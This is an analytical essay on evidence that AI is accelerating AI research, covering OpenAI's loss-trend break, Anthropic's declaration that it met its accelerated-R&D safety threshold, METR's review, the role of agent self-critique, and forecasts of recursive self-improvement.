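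The break may have a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that it coincides with a model that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as the product of two years of research, and that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining during those two years. Solving that problem would have let OpenAI use a backlog of human research and idle computing power all at once. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but considers it the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. It accounts well for a sudden drop, but would be less convincing if loss kept falling at the new rate after OpenAI had used up the backlog.

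OpenAI's loss broke with its trend while two capability indexes didn't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's hypothesis for why this happened, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model can gain on benchmarks by reasoning for longer, without predicting text any better, so loss and benchmark scores can improve at different times. METR published the idea as a research note, with less review than its full reports.

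### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly be due to AI automating that research rather than to more compute or other inputs.

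In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

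Anthropic then wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

The policy allows this because either observation or expectation is enough. That is sensible for a safety policy, since a company that waited for several quarters of clear data would introduce its safeguards late. But it also means that the announcement doesn't show that Anthropic measured a doubling of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic didn't claim this in its own statement.

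The two doublings also use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. METR considers it possible that Anthropic was unusually slow during those months. If so, progress could be twice as fast by METR's comparison and still fall short of the policy's standard.

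### Where critique enters the work

A coding agent at an AI company typically drafts some code, runs it, reads the errors and repairs them. This is self-critique with an outside check, and each agent may do it many times in a day. But several other steps lie between a repaired program and a better model:

1. Someone decides which idea is worth testing.
2. An agent writes and repairs the code for the experiment.
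3. The experiment runs, often on expensive hardware.
4. Researchers, with help from agents, interpret the result and choose what to keep.
5. The company combines the successful changes in a new training run.
6. The new model replaces the old one in the agents, and perhaps does the same work better.

Critique helps most in the second step. It can also help with the fourth, but checking whether a result is meaningful is harder than checking whether a program crashes. Some useful discoveries hardly involve critique. For example, AlphaEvolve reduced Gemini's training time by relying on a program that measured the speed of each proposal.

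Kwa's formulas give a rough idea of how much critique could matter. Suppose critique doubled the amount of useful code, which is generous given how well coding agents did in Lin and colleagues' experiment without being able to run the project's code. Each researcher's output would then rise by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. With compute unchanged, overall progress would be 1.41^0.55, or about 1.21, times as fast. That 21% speedup would be valuable to a company, but it is far less than the total acceleration METR estimated.

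The formulas could underestimate the effect of critique if long tasks are impossible without it. An agent that can't notice its own mistakes may be useless on a week-long project, even if it does well on small bugs. Removing critique would then eliminate some kinds of work, a larger loss than the reduction in lines of code.

METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff saw "signs of life". The system that improves the models therefore still includes the people who choose and interpret experiments.

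### How a company could isolate it

No published evidence compares AI research done with self-critique to the same research done without it. A company could make that comparison by randomly assigning research projects to two groups with the same model, the same tests and the same budgets for tokens, experiments and staff time. Agents in one group could inspect and revise their work, while agents in the other would have to spend the same number of tokens on fresh attempts, with the best chosen by test score.

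The outcome measure should be the quality of small models trained with each group's discoveries, because lines of code and staff impressions would have the problems described above. If the groups did equally well, critique would add nothing beyond what more attempts could achieve.

To test whether better critics also speed up later progress, the company could have the same model write the code and vary only the critic. One group would use a critic from the previous generation and another the newest. If the newer critic led to larger improvements in the trained models, and a critic built from those models did better still, self-critique would be contributing to recursive improvement.

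Reasoning models complicate this experiment because they check their work while they think. Banning a separate round of critique would leave those checks in place, and limiting the model's thinking would also remove much of its other reasoning. The company could instead compare versions of the model with more or less training in self-correction, but those versions would probably differ in other abilities too.

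Participants can also bias the experiment by withholding tasks. METR (2026) found that its controlled trial of AI tools was becoming unreliable because developers didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed were holding back some tasks for that reason, so the trial was missing tasks on which AI probably helped most. Comparing two kinds of agent would avoid much of this problem because everyone would keep an AI assistant. Discoveries could still spread from one group to the other. The experiment would also have to use small models, because full-size training runs are too few and too expensive to randomise.

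### One doubling or many

Doubled progress over one year doesn't show whether the acceleration is compounding. Suppose the pace doubled in October 2025 and then stayed there, or alternatively began at its old level and doubled smoothly every year. Total progress, in years' worth at the old pace, would be:

| Years after October 2025 | Pace doubles once | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
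| 2 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 10.1 |

Both first-year totals fall within the range of METR's alternative analyses, and the second-year totals are almost the same. The paths separate clearly only in the third year. Even then, an outsider would need to know whether the pace kept rising because of better AI or because of additional hardware and staff.

Forecasters have to fill this gap with judgement. Cotra argues that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly extrapolates to full recursive self-improvement, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding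 gives some support to the view that the acceleration will compound, but Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, and a bottleneck may be hard to see until it slows progress.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

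Mathematics and AI research both reward long chains of technical reasoning, but proof checkers can verify a proof much faster than researchers can test a new training method. Fast progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence about what models can do with a reliable verifier, but weaker evidence about how quickly they can improve a process that lacks one.

In a debate that Patel published later in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. The two forecasts differ more on dates than on what is possible, since Erdil considers an early explosion likely enough to take seriously. They also concern different milestones, because AI could match the best AI researchers without automating every job. Neither forecast adds a new measurement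 to METR's, so they don't separately confirm METR's estimate.

Eryk Salvaggio, a writer and critic of AI, objects to the term "self-improvement", arguing that the "self" here is a company, with its people and machines. Anthropic's evidence fits this view well. Claude writes code, but employees set its goals, the company buys the chips, and the next model comes from a training process that people designed.

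The objection doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because a company could compound its own improvements even if no single model in it could. Good's argument needs each generation of designers to produce better designers, and those designers could be teams of people and machines. But if Anthropic's progress doubles after it hires more researchers and gives them more chips and better agents, that shows only that the company has become better at improving its models. No company has published an experiment that shows how much of that ability would remain if only the model were left.
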